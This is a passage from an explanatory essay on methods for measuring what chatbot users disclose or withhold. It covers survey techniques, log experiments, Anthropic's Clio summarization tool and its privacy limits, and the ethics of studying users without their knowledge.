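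In one meta-analysis, randomized response raised reported rates of stigmatized behavior by an average of 11 points, but it also did poorly in many of the studies that could check answers against records. One likely reason is that the elaborate procedure makes people think the question must be dangerous. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23% of participants trusted the technique to keep them completely anonymous, although more than 79% said they understood the instructions.

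Neither method helps when people lie to protect their image of themselves. If the accountant tells himself he only drinks before work on bad days, a spinner won't make his answer more accurate. Researchers who want to use these methods on chatbot users should first test whether they work better than asking directly about something a company can verify, such as whether a user deleted any chats last month. They could then use them to ask what questions users withheld from the chatbot, where nobody can verify the answers.

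### What students say about using AI

People may not admit to using AI, let alone say what they hid from it. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students for their 2026 conference paper, *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If students answered both questions accurately, the two figures should be close, since the respondents are one another's peers.

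The researchers then asked undergraduates in a second survey to explain the gap, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The students mostly mentioned shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students also don't want their peers to think they are dishonest. They may also fear punishment. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that some teachers threaten harsh consequences for using AI.

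These explanations are good evidence that some students underreport their use, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure how many. Students may also overestimate how much others use AI, perhaps because a few heavy users are conspicuous. The gap was much smaller in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of 474 students at a liberal arts college. They estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% reported using it themselves at least occasionally, for any purpose.

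Researchers can't treat a survey as the truth and correct a log to match it. If both show that 60% of students use a chatbot, the true figure could still be higher, because the log misses students who use another service and the survey misses those who won't admit to using one.

### Experiments and comparisons using logs

A company could measure part of the observer effect by randomly varying its privacy notices. For a month, half of a group of users might see a line above the chat saying that staff review some conversations, while the other half see the usual screen. Because users are assigned at random, any difference between the groups beyond random variation must come from the notice. The company should assign whole accounts rather than single chats, so that the same person doesn't see the notice in some chats but not others. To detect a fall in emotional conversations from 1.9% to 1.7%,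 it would need about 70,000 users per group if it counted one conversation from each user.

The company should count conversations and deletions as well as each subject's share, since a notice that put people off every subject equally would leave the shares unchanged. It would also need to check whether people were writing more guardedly, which could mislead the classifier. Most importantly, the experiment measures the effect of a reminder, not of observation itself, because users in both groups may already suspect that someone can read their chats. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that even a reassuring notice could backfire, because stressing anonymity can make people think a question is sensitive. They also cite an experiment with money-sharing games in which making participants anonymous to the experimenters had no significant effect.

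Comparing deleted with retained chats, as OpenAI proposed in the New York Times case, would provide the ratio that was assumed in calculating the bounds above. The company would run the same classifier on a random sample of each during the weeks before it erases the deleted chats, and publish only the totals. If 5% of chats were deleted and 4% of those were emotional, compared with 1.9% of the rest, the share among all chats would be about 2.0%. This estimate assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, and it doesn't account for questions people never typed.

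Before-and-after studies can estimate the effect of real news if researchers also have a comparison group that the news didn't reach. Suppose a story about staff reading chats runs only in German newspapers. The emotional share falls from 2.0% to 1.6% among German speakers and from 2.0% to 1.9% among Polish speakers. Subtracting the Polish change from the German one leaves a fall of 0.3 percentage points, which researchers can attribute to the story if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That assumption is more credible if the groups had moved together for months beforehand. The effect of a new model released in both countries on the same day would mostly cancel out, but it could ruin a study of Germany alone. If some Polish users hear the story too, the estimate will be too small.

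Finally, researchers could survey users and, with permission, compare the answers with their logs. This would show how many people deny discussing their mental health with a chatbot when their logs show that they did. They should use chats written before the survey, because being asked about privacy may change what people write afterwards. But people who agree to this are probably less secretive than those who refuse, and logs can't confirm that someone wanted to ask a question and held back.

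### How Clio summarizes chats

Several of these designs require a company to analyze private conversations, which Anthropic's tool Clio can do without researchers reading them. Suppose the accountant asks Claude how to stop drinking before work and names his employer.

Clio first uses a small language model to read each chat and answer a set question about it, such as what the user wants. The model is instructed to leave out private details, so it might write "The user wants help to stop drinking before work." Clio then converts this sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups sentences with similar numbers using a standard algorithm called k-means. A larger model reads some of the sentences in each group and writes a title and short description, perhaps "Help people cut down on alcohol," again without private details.

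Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organization. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, and the analyst sees only titles, descriptions and numbers. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio's developers tested its privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. A language model found private information in about 10% of the original chats, 1.5% of the one-sentence summaries and none of the final descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could still leak private details from synthetic medical chats. Anthropic later hired privacy specialists from Imperial College London, who could not identify any user from the results it was about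 to publish.

Clio sorts frank conversations well. It put 94% of about 19,500 invented chats with known subjects in the right category, and 84% of a second set about troubling subjects such as making illegal drugs. Claude wrote all of these chats, so the test doesn't show how Clio handles a real person who is disguising a problem.

Clio's groups are also a poor way to measure prevalence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, though about 10% cover several subjects. If the accountant first asks for help with a spreadsheet, his drinking may not be counted. Clio's instructions also favor describing harm clearly, which can make ordinary chats sound worse than they are. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories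 for measuring prevalence. Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't cover judgments about users' emotions, which matter most in studies of welfare.

Clio can reduce selection bias because it lets researchers include people who would never donate their chats. It can't recover what users left out of their messages, and it could reduce such omissions only if users knew about it and wrote more freely as a result. Anthropic has published a long paper about Clio and a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, but few users are likely to have read either. Many people haven't heard that staff read chats, and a tool that summarizes them is probably less well known.

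Users who learn about Clio may not be reassured. According to the help page, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work, and authorized staff can link those results to individual accounts. A user who is merely embarrassed might be glad that researchers see only summaries, but one who fears the police would have little reason to write more freely. Tamkin and colleagues worried that some users would find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less. Anthropic could test this by telling a random group of users about Clio and seeing whether their conversations changed.

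### Observing people without telling them

The surest way to keep observation from changing behavior is not to tell people they are being observed. Those who favor this can argue that aggregate research does little harm to any one user and may help many. If a company found that its chatbot was encouraging delusions, for example, it could fix the problem. They can also argue that asking permission first might remove the people the company most needed to study. Anthropic argues that learning some users are job hunting exposes no one, because this is true of millions of people.

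One objection is that people have a right to decide who studies their private conversations, even if nobody can identify them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage may not want to contribute to research on grief. Aggregate results can also harm people who were never in the data. If a study reported that accountants often ask about drinking at work, employers might become suspicious of accountants who have never used a chatbot. Anthropic recognizes this risk and says researchers should deal with it when they design a study.

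Users' acceptance of terms that allow such analysis is a weak defense for companies when few people read the terms. Asking for explicit permission is better but brings back selection bias. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers shows both approaches. For one study, Anthropic took programming sessions only from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It describes no such condition for the ordinary Claude chats in the other two studies.

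A company that hides a study to get candid data could also make its later data worse, because people who find out may write more guardedly for years. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's design partly to avoid losing users' trust.

A compromise is to tell users plainly that the company studies chats in aggregate, but not when each study happens or what it is about, and then to publish the results. Users could object or leave, and they would have no particular study in mind as they typed. The notice might still make some of them more careful, but the company could estimate how much by showing it to randomly chosen users first.

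Some designs need stricter limits. Every notice in a notice experiment should be true. Telling half the users that nobody can ever read their chats would create the sharpest contrast, but if that were false, someone might confess to a crime because of it, and a court could later order the company to hand over the chat. Deleted chats are a harder case because users asked the company to erase them, not to count them first. Publishing only totals protects those users' identities but doesn't follow their wishes. A company could ask for permission when someone presses "delete," but those with the most to hide would probably say no, and the comparison would again lack the chats it was meant to measure.
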